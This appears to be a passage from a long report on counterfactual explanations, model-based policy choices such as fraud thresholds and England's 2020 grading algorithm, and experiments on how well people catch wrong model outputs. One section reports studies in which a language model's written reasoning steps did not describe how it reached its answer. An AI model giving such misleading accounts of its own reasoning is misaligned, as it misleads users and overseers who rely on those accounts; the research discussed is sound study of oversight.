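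Advice limited to feasible changes would never mention a parent's nationality, just as it hid the role of age from the rejected 65-year-old borrower. Some objections concern how the decision was made rather than the person's data. The Robodebt recipients needed to challenge the averaging, and the plaintiffs in Minnesota are challenging the alleged absence of a doctor's judgement. To make these objections, people need to know the rule and who applied it, which a list of changes to their own record will not tell them.

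An objection does little good unless it reaches someone who can act on it. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that human oversight depends partly on the relationship between the professionals who use a system and the people their decisions affect. In a benefits office, this could mean that the official who reads the payslip can cancel the debt and report that the formula keeps producing similar ones.

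## Using models to choose a policy

An official may be able to cancel one person's mistaken debt, but only someone with more authority can change the formula that keeps producing such debts. Choosing a better formula requires comparing rules, and a counterfactual explanation of one person's output is only a small part of the evidence needed for that. People can easily overestimate what it shows, because researchers who study the effects of policies also use the word "counterfactual", with a different meaning.

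### Three "what if" questions

Suppose a benefits agency has a fraud model that gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and staff investigate every claim that scores at least 0.7. The head of the agency is considering a threshold of 0.6. She could ask three questions:

| Question | Possible answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What change to this claim would have changed the model's output? | A claim that scored 0.65 would have scored 0.55 if the claimant had not recently moved house. | Access to the model |
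| Which claims would staff treat differently under the new threshold? | They would also investigate 500 claims with scores between 0.6 and 0.7. | Scores for all claims, and checks of a sample to see how many are wrong |
| What would happen to people if the threshold changed? | The agency would overpay less, but some eligible people would stop claiming. | A trial, or a causal analysis of past changes |

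Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, describe a counterfactual as having an IF part and a THEN part. Someone looking for a counterfactual explanation starts with the desired output and searches for an IF that would produce it. Someone studying a policy instead chooses the IF, such as a lower threshold, and estimates the THEN. The estimate is usually an average over many people, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the policy.

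Explanations of single claims can still help to describe a rule if somebody collects enough of them. Suppose 300 of the 500 additional claims would have scored below 0.6 if the claimant had not recently moved. The head of the agency would then learn that the new threshold mostly affects people who have recently moved, but not how many of them the agency had overpaid.

### Lowering the threshold

To find out, the agency investigates every claim above 0.6 in a batch of 10,000, with these results:

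| Threshold | Claims flagged | Wrongly paid | Correctly paid | Share wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 400 | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| Difference | 500 | 60 | 440 | 12% |

The lower threshold adds 500 investigations and finds 60 more errors, or about one for every eight added investigations. The first two rows suggest a rate of one in five under the new rule, but that rate includes 120 errors the agency is already finding.

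Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the cost of an investigation, the cost of an error, and the harm an investigation does to a correctly paid claimant. Suppose an investigation costs $200 of staff time and each error found saves $2,000. The extra investigations would save 60 × $2,000 = $120,000 and cost 500 × $200 = $100,000. The remaining $20,000 has to outweigh the harm to 440 correctly paid claimants, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only if the average harm is below about $45. The same calculation for the 0.7 threshold, compared with no investigations, gives a limit of about $571. An agency that puts the harm at $100 should therefore keep the threshold at 0.7.

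The model can't supply the $100. The harm depends partly on whether the agency stops payments during the investigation. A claimant whose payments stop may miss the rent, while one whose payments continue may only have to find some documents. Some people would reject the calculation because they think savings for the state can't compensate for suspicion of an innocent person. Others would object that it treats honest mistakes and deliberate fraud alike, or that staff should work on late applications instead. A more accurate model could put fewer innocent people under suspicion, but it wouldn't settle these disagreements.

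The table also leaves out the 9,100 claims below 0.6. If staff check a random 500 of them and find 5 errors, the best estimate is that 91 of the 9,100 are wrong, though the true number could easily be from about 30 to 210.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some policy choices require only a good prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is, while someone in a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

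Their formula separates the two problems. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision. For an umbrella, that benefit depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term is the benefit of changing the outcome, so estimating it requires causal knowledge. This term is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect the rain. A rain dance has no use except to bring rain, so its first term is zero.

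Their real example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans on Medicare. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year of the operation has gone through the pain for little benefit. Of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, only 4.2 per cent died between one and twelve months later. As with the fraud threshold, the average included a group with a very different result. A model fitted to insurance claims from before the surgery could pick out a tenth of patients of whom 24 per cent died in that period.

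Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that giving those operations instead to eligible patients of median risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. The change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived. Whether that is fair to them is again a value judgement.

The case also relies on more causal knowledge than the umbrella comparison suggests. Doctors already knew from other research that the surgery improves patients' lives. The researchers also had to consider whether the riskiest patients were in more pain and would have gained more from the surgery. They found no sign of this in the number of visits, injections and physiotherapy sessions before surgery, but those numbers measure pain only indirectly.

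Choosing which existing claims to investigate is mostly a prediction problem, because an investigation doesn't change whether the agency has already overpaid someone. Estimating how a new threshold would affect future claims is closer to a causal problem, since people may claim differently once they know about the threshold.

### Risk under a particular decision

Past outcomes reflect past decisions, as with the asthmatic patients whom intensive care had saved. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in child protection. Workers at hotlines for suspected child abuse decide which calls to investigate, and some American counties give them a risk score. They need to know what would happen without an investigation, but the usual model bases its prediction on what happened after similar calls, including those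 that led to an investigation.

Suppose workers receive 100 calls of the same kind. They investigate 80, and 8 of those lead to another report within six months. They do not investigate the other 20, and 8 of those also lead to another report. The usual model gives all such calls a risk of 16 per cent, because 16 of the 100 led to another report. Without an investigation, the risk was 8 in 20, or 40 per cent. A worker who trusted the 16 per cent might stop investigating these calls, even though the investigations had worked.

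Coston and colleagues therefore train a model only on calls that nobody investigated. To test it, they need to estimate the risk without investigation for every call, including the investigated ones. They start with an estimate s for each call, and for the uninvestigated calls they add a correction:

(Y − s) ÷ (probability of no investigation),

where Y is 1 if there was another report and 0 if not. Suppose s is 0.3 for all 100 calls, which is too low. It implies 6 further reports among the 20 uninvestigated calls, but there were 8. Since only a fifth of the calls went uninvestigated, each of those calls has to represent five, and the shortfall of 2 becomes 10. The corrected total is 30 + 10 = 40 reports per 100 calls, which is right. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it still works if either the risk estimates or the probabilities are wrong, as long as the other is right.

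They tested this on more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. The usual model looked better when judged against recorded outcomes. But if workers had investigated only the half of calls it rated riskiest, they would have missed nearly 50 per cent of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home. With the model that predicted risk without investigation, they would have missed 27 per cent. Removal from home depends on social workers' judgement, so it is not an independent measure of danger, but it is a much better check than outcomes that the investigations had improved.

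The method assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the worker's decision and the child's risk. If the workers left the 20 calls alone because the callers sounded unreliable, and nobody recorded this, the risk to the other 80 children was probably higher than 40 per cent. Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for their data but acknowledge that nobody can test it.

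Past interventions can also distort fairness audits. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where only boys can attend tutoring, because it clashes with the girls' sports practice, and everyone with a tutor passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise false alarms about boys and none about girls. This is less of a problem for audits of welfare fraud models like Amsterdam's, because investigators check whether a past claim was correct, which their investigation cannot change.

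### When people respond to the rule

Coston and colleagues also assume that investigating one family does not affect what happens to another. That is plausible for a single call, but not for a policy that doubles investigations without adding staff, because each family would get less attention.

People also change their behaviour when a rule changes. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that governments cannot reliably predict the effects of a new economic policy from patterns in past data, because those patterns depend on how people responded to the old policy. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, was about models of whole economies, but it also applies to the fraud model.

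Suppose the model has learned that claims without a payslip are often wrong. Once the agency starts to investigate more of them, dishonest claimants may forge payslips, and the model would then find fewer than 60 additional errors. Honest claimants whose employers refuse to provide payslips may give up their claims. Overpayments might then fall because these people had stopped claiming, and the agency's statistics would not show that this was the reason. The policy could also work better than forecast if the prospect of investigation deterred fraud. The 10,000 old claims do not show which of these effects would be largest.

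The agency could test the lower threshold in randomly chosen offices and compare errors, waiting times and abandoned claims with those in the other offices. But a short trial can miss responses that develop only after a rule becomes permanent and widely known, so the agency should keep measuring these outcomes after it adopts the new threshold.

The critique is stronger when people can easily change the model's inputs. Older patients can do little about their risk of dying within a year, though their doctors might record fewer illnesses if a high risk score would keep a patient from getting an operation. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest studying how people react when regulators or police change the algorithms they use to target checks.

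### England's school grades in 2020

In 2020 a model set the exam grades of students across England, so choosing the model meant choosing the policy. In March the government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus, but students still needed grades, especially in A levels, the exams at 18 that universities use for admission. The exam regulator asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

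Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator did not simply use the teachers' grades. At A level, 37.7 per cent of them were A or A*, compared with 25.2 per cent of actual grades in 2019. Some schools had also been more generous than others. Earlier research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual kept the rankings and calculated the grades in three main steps:

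1. Take the grades that the school's students achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. Adjust them if this year's students had better or worse results in earlier exams.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.

Ofqual illustrates the first step with a school where 89 students took a subject over three years. Six got an A*, and four failed. If 30 similar students took it in 2020, the model would award roughly two A*s, four As, seven Bs, nine Cs, five Ds, two Es and one fail. The student ranked last would fail because a few earlier students had failed. Even if her teacher had estimated a D, it would make no difference in a class of this size. One counterfactual explanation is that she would have got an E if the teacher had ranked her one place higher, and a classmate would have failed instead.

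The aggregate checks were encouraging. Ofqual tested 11 approaches on past data and chose one of the most accurate. Among schools with at least ten students in a subject, the chosen approach predicted more than 90 per cent of students' 2019 grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual's equality analysis found no evidence of bias against particular groups. The share of A and A* grades rose by only 2.4 percentage points.

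These checks were weaker than they look. Ofqual compared the model's accuracy with the consistency of ordinary exam marking, but the comparison assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly. Ofqual also reports that 96.4 per cent of calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, so about 26,000 of some 718,000 A-level grades differed by two or more. Even an error of one grade can cost a student a place, because university offers often specify exact grades.

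The results also depended on class size. Where a school had few students in a subject, the model relied partly or wholly on the teachers' grades, which were usually higher. About 98 per cent of schools and colleges offering German had groups small enough for this, compared with 29 per cent for mathematics. The share of students with at least an A was 15.8 percentage points above Ofqual's national prediction in German, and 0.4 points above it in mathematics. Ofqual had a good statistical reason for treating small classes differently, but this put students in large classes at a disadvantage.

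Students at improving schools had another reason to object. Ofqual decided to ignore trends because few schools' results move steadily in one direction. Only 0.8 per cent of schools had improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. Ignoring trends made the model more reliable overall, but it meant that an able student at a school with poor past results could not benefit from the school's improvement. One of the emails in Schools Week (John Dickens, 2021) had warned that the method would judge students on their schools' past results and "not on individual merit".

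A-level results came out on 13 August. Students whose grades were well below their teachers' estimates protested, and some had lost university places. Four days later, the government and Ofqual dropped the calculated grades. Ofqual's chair acknowledged that the method had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. People had seen from individual cases what the rule meant for a student who had done nothing to deserve a low grade, although no aggregate check had failed in those four days.

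Ofqual had accepted from the start that some students would get a lower grade than they would have earned. It had also consulted the public, and 54 per cent of respondents agreed with giving past statistics more weight than teachers' grades. They may have seen the rule as a way to predict results, which is how Ofqual tested it. But people expect a grade to reflect a student's own work, and a more accurate prediction based on other students' results would not have satisfied them. If the model had been permanent, a class could also have worked harder than any before it without getting more As, unless the model adjusted for the class's earlier exam results.

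More people could have objected in time if they had seen the consequences earlier. Schools learned from *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that the precise details of the model would not be published until results day. Publishing the model's results for a few invented students, changing only the school each attended, would have shown the public how much the school mattered.

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) states that students in the end received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The model therefore could not lower anyone's grade below the teacher's, but at least as many students got an A or A* as their teachers had proposed. Students with generous teachers kept their advantage over those with strict ones, and students from other years had to compete with the inflated grades, both of which Ofqual had designed the model to prevent.

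### Evidence from policy makers

It is hard to find studies from 2025 or 2026 in which officials used counterfactual explanations to choose a policy, and there may be none. *Discovering Sparse Counterfactual Factors via Latent Adjustment for Survey-based Community Intervention* (2026) notes that existing methods mainly explain models or advise individuals, and do not look for policy changes that would affect a group. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) comes closer to the question of a policy's effects by asking language models whether an outcome in a given country and year would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without a particular policy. This tests the models' causal reasoning, not whether an explanation helps an official choose.

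Experiments on individual decisions cannot fill this gap, because an official who gets better at spotting mistaken fraud flags may still choose a threshold that produces too many of them. For a direct test, researchers could ask officials to choose between two thresholds whose effects a trial has already measured. They would show some officials counterfactual explanations and others only the error rates, then count how often each group chose the threshold that better met a goal fixed in advance.

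## How well people catch wrong outputs, with and without counterfactuals

Researchers have run many more experiments on decisions about individual cases than on policy choices. They usually show people a case and a model's output, ask for a decision, and count how often people follow the model. That count is hard to interpret because people should follow the model only when its output is correct.

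### Why more trust is not better judgement

People rely on a model appropriately if they can tell its correct outputs from its wrong ones and act on the difference. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude towards the model. A nurse may follow a model she distrusts because the hospital requires her to. A doctor may trust a model because its outputs usually match her judgment, even if she and the model are sometimes both wrong.

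Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The hospital adds explanations, and doctors then accept its outputs more often:

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| With explanations | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 71 |

The doctors would probably report more trust, and they make one more correct decision. But they now accept 85 per cent of both the correct and the wrong outputs, so they no longer tell them apart. If they accepted every output without checking it, they would make 80 correct decisions.

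An experiment can measure how well people catch wrong outputs only if it includes wrong outputs and counts responses to them separately. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. They classed the effect of explanations and other aids as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they are weak evidence about doctors or caseworkers.

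In the survey *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 45 of 57 clinicians said that understanding a model's outputs increases their trust. The same number were concerned about overreliance. A survey cannot show whether explanations that increase trust also increase overreliance.

Earlier experiments found that people can rely on models too little or too much. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues reported that people often ignored a model that was more accurate than they were. In 2022, Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters models of different quality to help assess job applications. Those with the better model did worse than those with the poorer one, apparently because they made less effort. If that is typical, staff at a hospital that buys a more accurate model may scrutinize the model's remaining mistakes less. More recent experiments have examined what happens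 when a model people believe is good starts to fail.

### Doctors with a faulty model

The earlier evidence also includes the best-known medical trial, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. Without a model, they were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard model raised this by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately biased other models, for instance by making one diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. When the clinicians also saw an explanation, their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance.

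Those explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, so the trial is not evidence against counterfactuals. A counterfactual might have shown the clinicians that the model would not have diagnosed pneumonia if the patient had been 79. That would have exposed the bias much more directly, though a busy clinician could still have missed it.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a model gradually fails. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with a model's help. The researchers told them that the model had been 96 per cent accurate in tests, but had set its outputs by hand so that it was correct on nine of the first ten recordings,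 six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

In the first block, the participants were right 81 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent, so they must have rejected between about 10 and 21 per cent of its correct outputs, depending on how many of the wrong ones they caught. In the last block, the model was always wrong and the participants were right 58 per cent of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, they must have accepted the model's wrong output the other 42 per cent of the time.

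Half the participants classified each recording before they saw the model's output. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not change significantly from block to block, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last three blocks, participants who saw the faulty model's output were more accurate than the model but less accurate than people working unaided.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the model had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the model went from nearly always right to always wrong. A hospital would have learned little about the model's reliability by surveying its doctors' trust.

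The group that judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt their own judgement instead of the model. This is plausible, especially since the participants apparently never learned which of their answers were right.

The experiment was artificial in some respects. The model always got worse and never recovered, and its failure was more extreme than most real ones. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a graph from a different recording, as another clue that something was wrong. They therefore cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the wrong outputs. The participants had no patient to examine. A doctor on a ward might notice other symptoms or order an ultrasound, but would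 also have less time and more distractions.

The results from the first block fit an argument in a JAMA essay from August 2026, as described by Medical Economics, that where a model alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors who try to correct it. But the last block is a good reason to keep the doctors, since without them every diagnosis would have been wrong. The essay's argument holds only while the model is consistently better, and someone has to notice when it no longer is.

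### Counterfactuals compared with attributions

Researchers who propose ways to compute counterfactuals still rarely test them on people. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 7 per cent of such papers include any user evaluation. Medical research on explanation more generally has a similar gap. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) screened 274 papers on healthcare applications and excluded 84 because they had no evaluation with users.

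The most relevant result on wrong outputs comes from a very small experiment in 2023, in which Lee and Chew asked 7 therapists and 10 laypeople to assess the movements of stroke patients with the help of a model that was sometimes wrong. Overreliance was 21 per cent lower with counterfactuals than with feature importance, a kind of attribution, but participants rated the counterfactuals as less usable.

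A counterfactual may help here because it gives the reviewer something specific to check. If the model would have called an exercise correct had the patient raised her arm ten degrees higher, the therapist can look at the arm again. With only a list of important features, the therapist would have no such check. But in a group of 17, a few people could have produced much of the difference, and the comparison was with attributions, which can themselves increase overreliance. Counterfactuals could therefore be better than attributions without being better than no explanation.

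Brown and colleagues, whose three explanations of a deterioration model appeared at the start, seem to have found the opposite. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients, each with an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule. The clinicians then rated statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), with these averages:

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
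|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Clinicians rated attributions highest on every statement. The differences were small but statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as the clinician's role and the order of the explanations. When the clinicians rated the three kinds of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

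The two experiments measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Lee and Chew counted how often people accepted wrong outputs. Brown and colleagues mostly asked people how they felt about the explanations. They could not have counted accepted errors because their study probably included no wrong outputs: the model rated all five patients as high-risk, and a clinical expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk. An attribution can be comfortable to read and increase trust in a correct output without helping people spot errors.

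Brown and colleagues did measure behaviour in one way, by asking the clinicians to rank the five facts that best indicated a patient's risk and to revise the ranking after each explanation. Attributions led to 0.81 changes on average, rules to 0.68 and counterfactuals to 0.54, though a change did not necessarily improve the ranking. The comparison favours attributions, since a list of inputs with importance scores is already close to a ranking. The displayed attributions also included every input that appeared in the other two explanations for that patient.

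People's stated views of models can also differ from how they use them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2021 in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it in practice. Preferences still matter, because clinicians may ignore a display they dislike. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, 18 of the 39 clinicians wanted several kinds of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals.

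### Ranges instead of single values

Röber and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals work better when they give a range of values, much like the regions on an Explanation Card, instead of an exact value. They recruited 236 people online to estimate house prices with a model's help. Each person got either no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it €50,000 lower.

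In the first part of the experiment, participants estimated the true price of a house while they could see the model's prediction and any explanation they had been given. Those with intervals did significantly better than those without explanations, but those with single counterfactuals did not. In the second part, participants had to predict the model's output themselves, and no explanation made them better at it. In the last part, they chose for each house whether they or the model should estimate the price. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations when participants could see all ten facts about the house, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of them.

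Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of explanation, so their results do not support their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the others. In the first part, intervals beat having no explanation, single counterfactuals narrowly missed doing so, and importance scores missed by more.

It is also unclear whether the extra reliance was a good thing. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the model more often probably improved their estimates on average. But they chose before seeing the model's estimate, so they had no chance to catch a wrong one. The researchers also did not vary the model's accuracy, so the increase in what they call demonstrated trust does not show whether intervals would make people just as willing to use a bad model. A different experiment would be needed to test whether people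 can tell which outputs to reject, as a reviewer of fraud flags must.

### Reasons against the output

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used wrong outputs deliberately and tried to reduce overreliance by arguing against the model. In work first published in 2025, they gave laypeople science questions and doctors short descriptions of invented patients to diagnose. Each participant worked through 30 cases in the same way:

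1. Answer without help.
2. See the model's answer and how confident it is.
3. Give a final answer.
4. Learn the correct answer.
5. Rate trust in the model from 0 to 10.

Doctors' trust ratings predicted their next decision. When doctors initially disagreed with the model and the model was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent if their trust was lower. When the model was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68 per cent of the time if their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. The model was about 71 per cent accurate, close to the doctors' own 74 per cent, so neither blindly accepting its diagnoses nor generally distrusting them was a good strategy.

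The researchers then showed some participants a counter-explanation, a short text with one or two reasons why the output might be wrong. When it appeared only after a trust rating above 8, overreliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23 per cent and accuracy rose by 8 to 20 per cent. It helped less when it appeared every time. With an overconfident model, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people read counter-explanations less carefully when every output comes with one.

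These texts, such as "It could also be bronchitis", give reasons to doubt the diagnosis. They are not counterfactual explanations, which anyone can check by rerunning the model. But the result about timing may well apply to counterfactuals too. A doctor who sees one with every alert may soon stop reading them, so a hospital might do better to show them selectively.

Trust ratings would be difficult to use for this on a real ward, because doctors rarely learn the correct answer within seconds and few would agree to rate their trust after every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's interactions with the model, but their methods were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. The medical evidence is also limited, as it comes from groups of about 20 doctors recruited online.

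### Written reasoning from language models

Some language models write out a series of apparent reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing this text to users encourages them to defer to the model. The steps resemble human deliberation, so the model appears able to reason. People also tend to believe that AI is more knowledgeable or objective than they are, and the combination makes deference attractive. The appearance of reasoning alone would not be a reason to defer, since most people can reason but few are qualified to advise on a drug dose.

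Lack and colleagues cite studies in which a model's reasoning steps did not describe how it reached its answer, and point out that users often see only a summary of the steps or a label such as "analysing". They also cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust even if its content is random. They would discourage developers from asking models to give users reasons at all, though they accept that the steps can make answers more accurate.

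They make their argument without running an experiment, and they describe part of the evidence for deference as anecdotal. Srinivasan and Thomason test part of the argument more directly. In one condition, participants always saw a few sentences, written by another language model, that supported the model's answer. Doctors in that condition diagnosed less accurately than doctors who saw only the answer and the confidence score. This supports the warning about fluent reasons, at least when users see them every time.

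But written reasons helped in other conditions. When the supporting text appeared only when trust was low, people rejected fewer correct outputs. In another experiment, with 60 laypeople, a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, answered each science question ten times and wrote out its reasoning each time. When trust was high, half the participants saw reasoning that led to the other answer, if the model had produced any. They accepted 42 per cent of the wrong answers at those moments, compared with 56 per cent among participants who saw no reasoning.

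Banning written reasons completely would therefore remove something useful. But users need to know that the text is an argument to check against the case, not a record of how the model works. It is safer still to change a fact in the case and rerun the model, as with the altered exam questions.

### Advice for people who want to reapply

Unlike reviewers, people who receive a refusal have to plan what to do next, often in circumstances the institution knows nothing about. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments on this kind of planning. Participants acted as career counsellors for college students who had been turned down for an internship. They read the refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as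 possible.

The model that had refused the students had no information about when the college offered each course. Suppose a letter tells a student that she would have been accepted with a course in databases, which the college offers only next spring. A programming course this autumn would also have been enough, but the letter does not mention it. A letter with reason codes, a list of the factors that counted most, might name programming and databases without saying what to do about either. She would have to work out a plan herself, and might notice that she can start with programming now.

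In the first experiment, students whose counsellors had seen a counterfactual were accepted about as often as those whose counsellors had seen reason codes. But when the timetable conflicted with the advice, counterfactuals led to later acceptance. Upadhyay and colleagues had expected this delay, but they had also expected counterfactuals to produce more acceptances. In the second experiment, they added the size of each factor's influence to the reason codes, with no significant improvement. In the third, participants saw two counterfactuals instead of one. This led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but they still came later when the timetable conflicted with the advice.

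In short written explanations of their choices, most participants focused on getting the student accepted and paid less attention to speed when they had counterfactuals. With reason codes, which list factors, they more often considered both. The specific instruction in a counterfactual apparently discouraged them from looking for a better plan. Yet they liked reason codes least in every experiment. Lee and Chew's participants also gave low ratings to the explanations that reduced their overreliance, so institutions should not choose explanations by popularity alone.

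The experiments used role-play with an artificial timetable, and a real applicant would have more at stake and more time to think. But the underlying problem is common. A lender may advise someone to earn $10,000 more without knowing that she cares for a child and cannot take extra shifts. If she had known that her use of credit mattered, she might have reduced that instead. A lender's letter could list the main reasons for the decision and then give two or more counterfactuals as examples, but these experiments did not test that combination.

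They also assumed that the refusal was correct and that the student had to change, so they provide no evidence on whether counterfactuals help people contest a mistake, such as the mother's savings in the benefit claimant's account. To test this, an experiment would have to put errors into some of the files and count how many people find them.

### Judging first

A popular remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the output. They then have to examine the case themselves, and the output becomes a second opinion instead of the starting point. Kraft and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this from a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often deferred to wrong advice unless the interface forced them to think.

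Schlicker and colleagues had some people judge heart sounds before seeing the model's output and found no benefit. In the last block, where the model was always wrong, these people gave the right final answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for people who saw the output first. With 24 people in each group, this is not strong evidence that judging first does harm. But those who judged first had often started with the right answer and then abandoned it. Judging first had made them think about the case, but it had not ensured that they trusted their conclusion. All the participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments also judged first, and many still switched to wrong answers.

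Kraft and colleagues had better results with a different task. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances in overnight recordings, using a model either from the start or as a check after they had finished. When specialists used the model as a check, those who also saw explanations and confidence scores were a median of about 30 per cent better at identifying disturbances than those who saw only its outputs. Using the model as a check also improved the total count, which matters most for diagnosis. But it took longer, and most of the specialists preferred help from the start.

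The difference may lie in what the model contributes. People searching hours of data will miss things, and the model can point them to places to check again. A doctor who has already judged a heart sound normal can't tell from the label "abnormal" what to recheck, and can only keep the answer or defer to the model. If this explanation is right, judging first works best when the model's output includes something to inspect. A counterfactual could provide that, but neither experiment tested one. The sleep experiment also mainly measured whether people improved with a good model, so it doesn't establish that they would reject a bad one.

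### Time, training and authority

Extra time seems to reduce overreliance. In one experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, laypeople with high trust accepted fewer wrong outputs when they had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. They received no additional information, so part of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from slowing people down. When trust was low, the researchers delayed the output by showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, but people still rejected about as many correct answers as before.

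Ten seconds is little time to spend on one diagnosis, but staff who handle hundreds of outputs a day will resent the delay and may find ways around it. It is also too short for checks that involve another person, such as calling an employer about a payslip. An institution that wants reviewers to scrutinize outputs properly has to give each of them fewer cases, which may cancel the savings it expected from the model.

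There is little evidence on training. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' experience did not affect the results, so general medical skill is apparently not enough. They had told participants how accurate the model was and which data its developers had used, which is roughly what a short training course might cover. That information was misleading once the model began to fail. It would make more sense to let people practise on cases the model gets wrong, with immediate feedback, and to include errors that a counterfactual can reveal. None of the experiments here tested such training.

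Reviewers can correct wrong outputs only if they have the authority to reject them. The staff who had to keep nursing stays within 1 per cent of a prediction may have had little of it. But participants in these experiments were free to reject any output, with no manager to object, and they still accepted many wrong ones. A rule that gives officials the final say will not by itself make them reject wrong outputs.

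Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share the work of detecting faults, partly by using software that tracks changes in a model's results. This is sensible, since one doctor sees too few cases to notice a pattern, but their experiment shows that simple tracking can fail. The model classified six of the first ten recordings as abnormal, then seven, six and five in the next three blocks of ten. Software that tracked only this share would have detected nothing unusual, even in the last block, where the model classified the correct proportion as abnormal but was wrong about all ten recordings. To detect the failure, a hospital would have had to compare the model's outputs with confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of patients, including those the model had classified as normal.

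## What the law requires

A law on model outputs can require an institution to explain a decision to the person it affects, to let a professional examine the basis for an output, or to make sure that somebody can overrule it. Fulfilling one of these duties does not fulfil the others. A benefits authority could clearly explain to a claimant why its software refused her claim, even though none of its officials has the power to change the refusal. A hospital could leave every diagnosis to a doctor but give the doctor no way to examine the basis for the model's suggestion.

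### Automated decisions in the European Union

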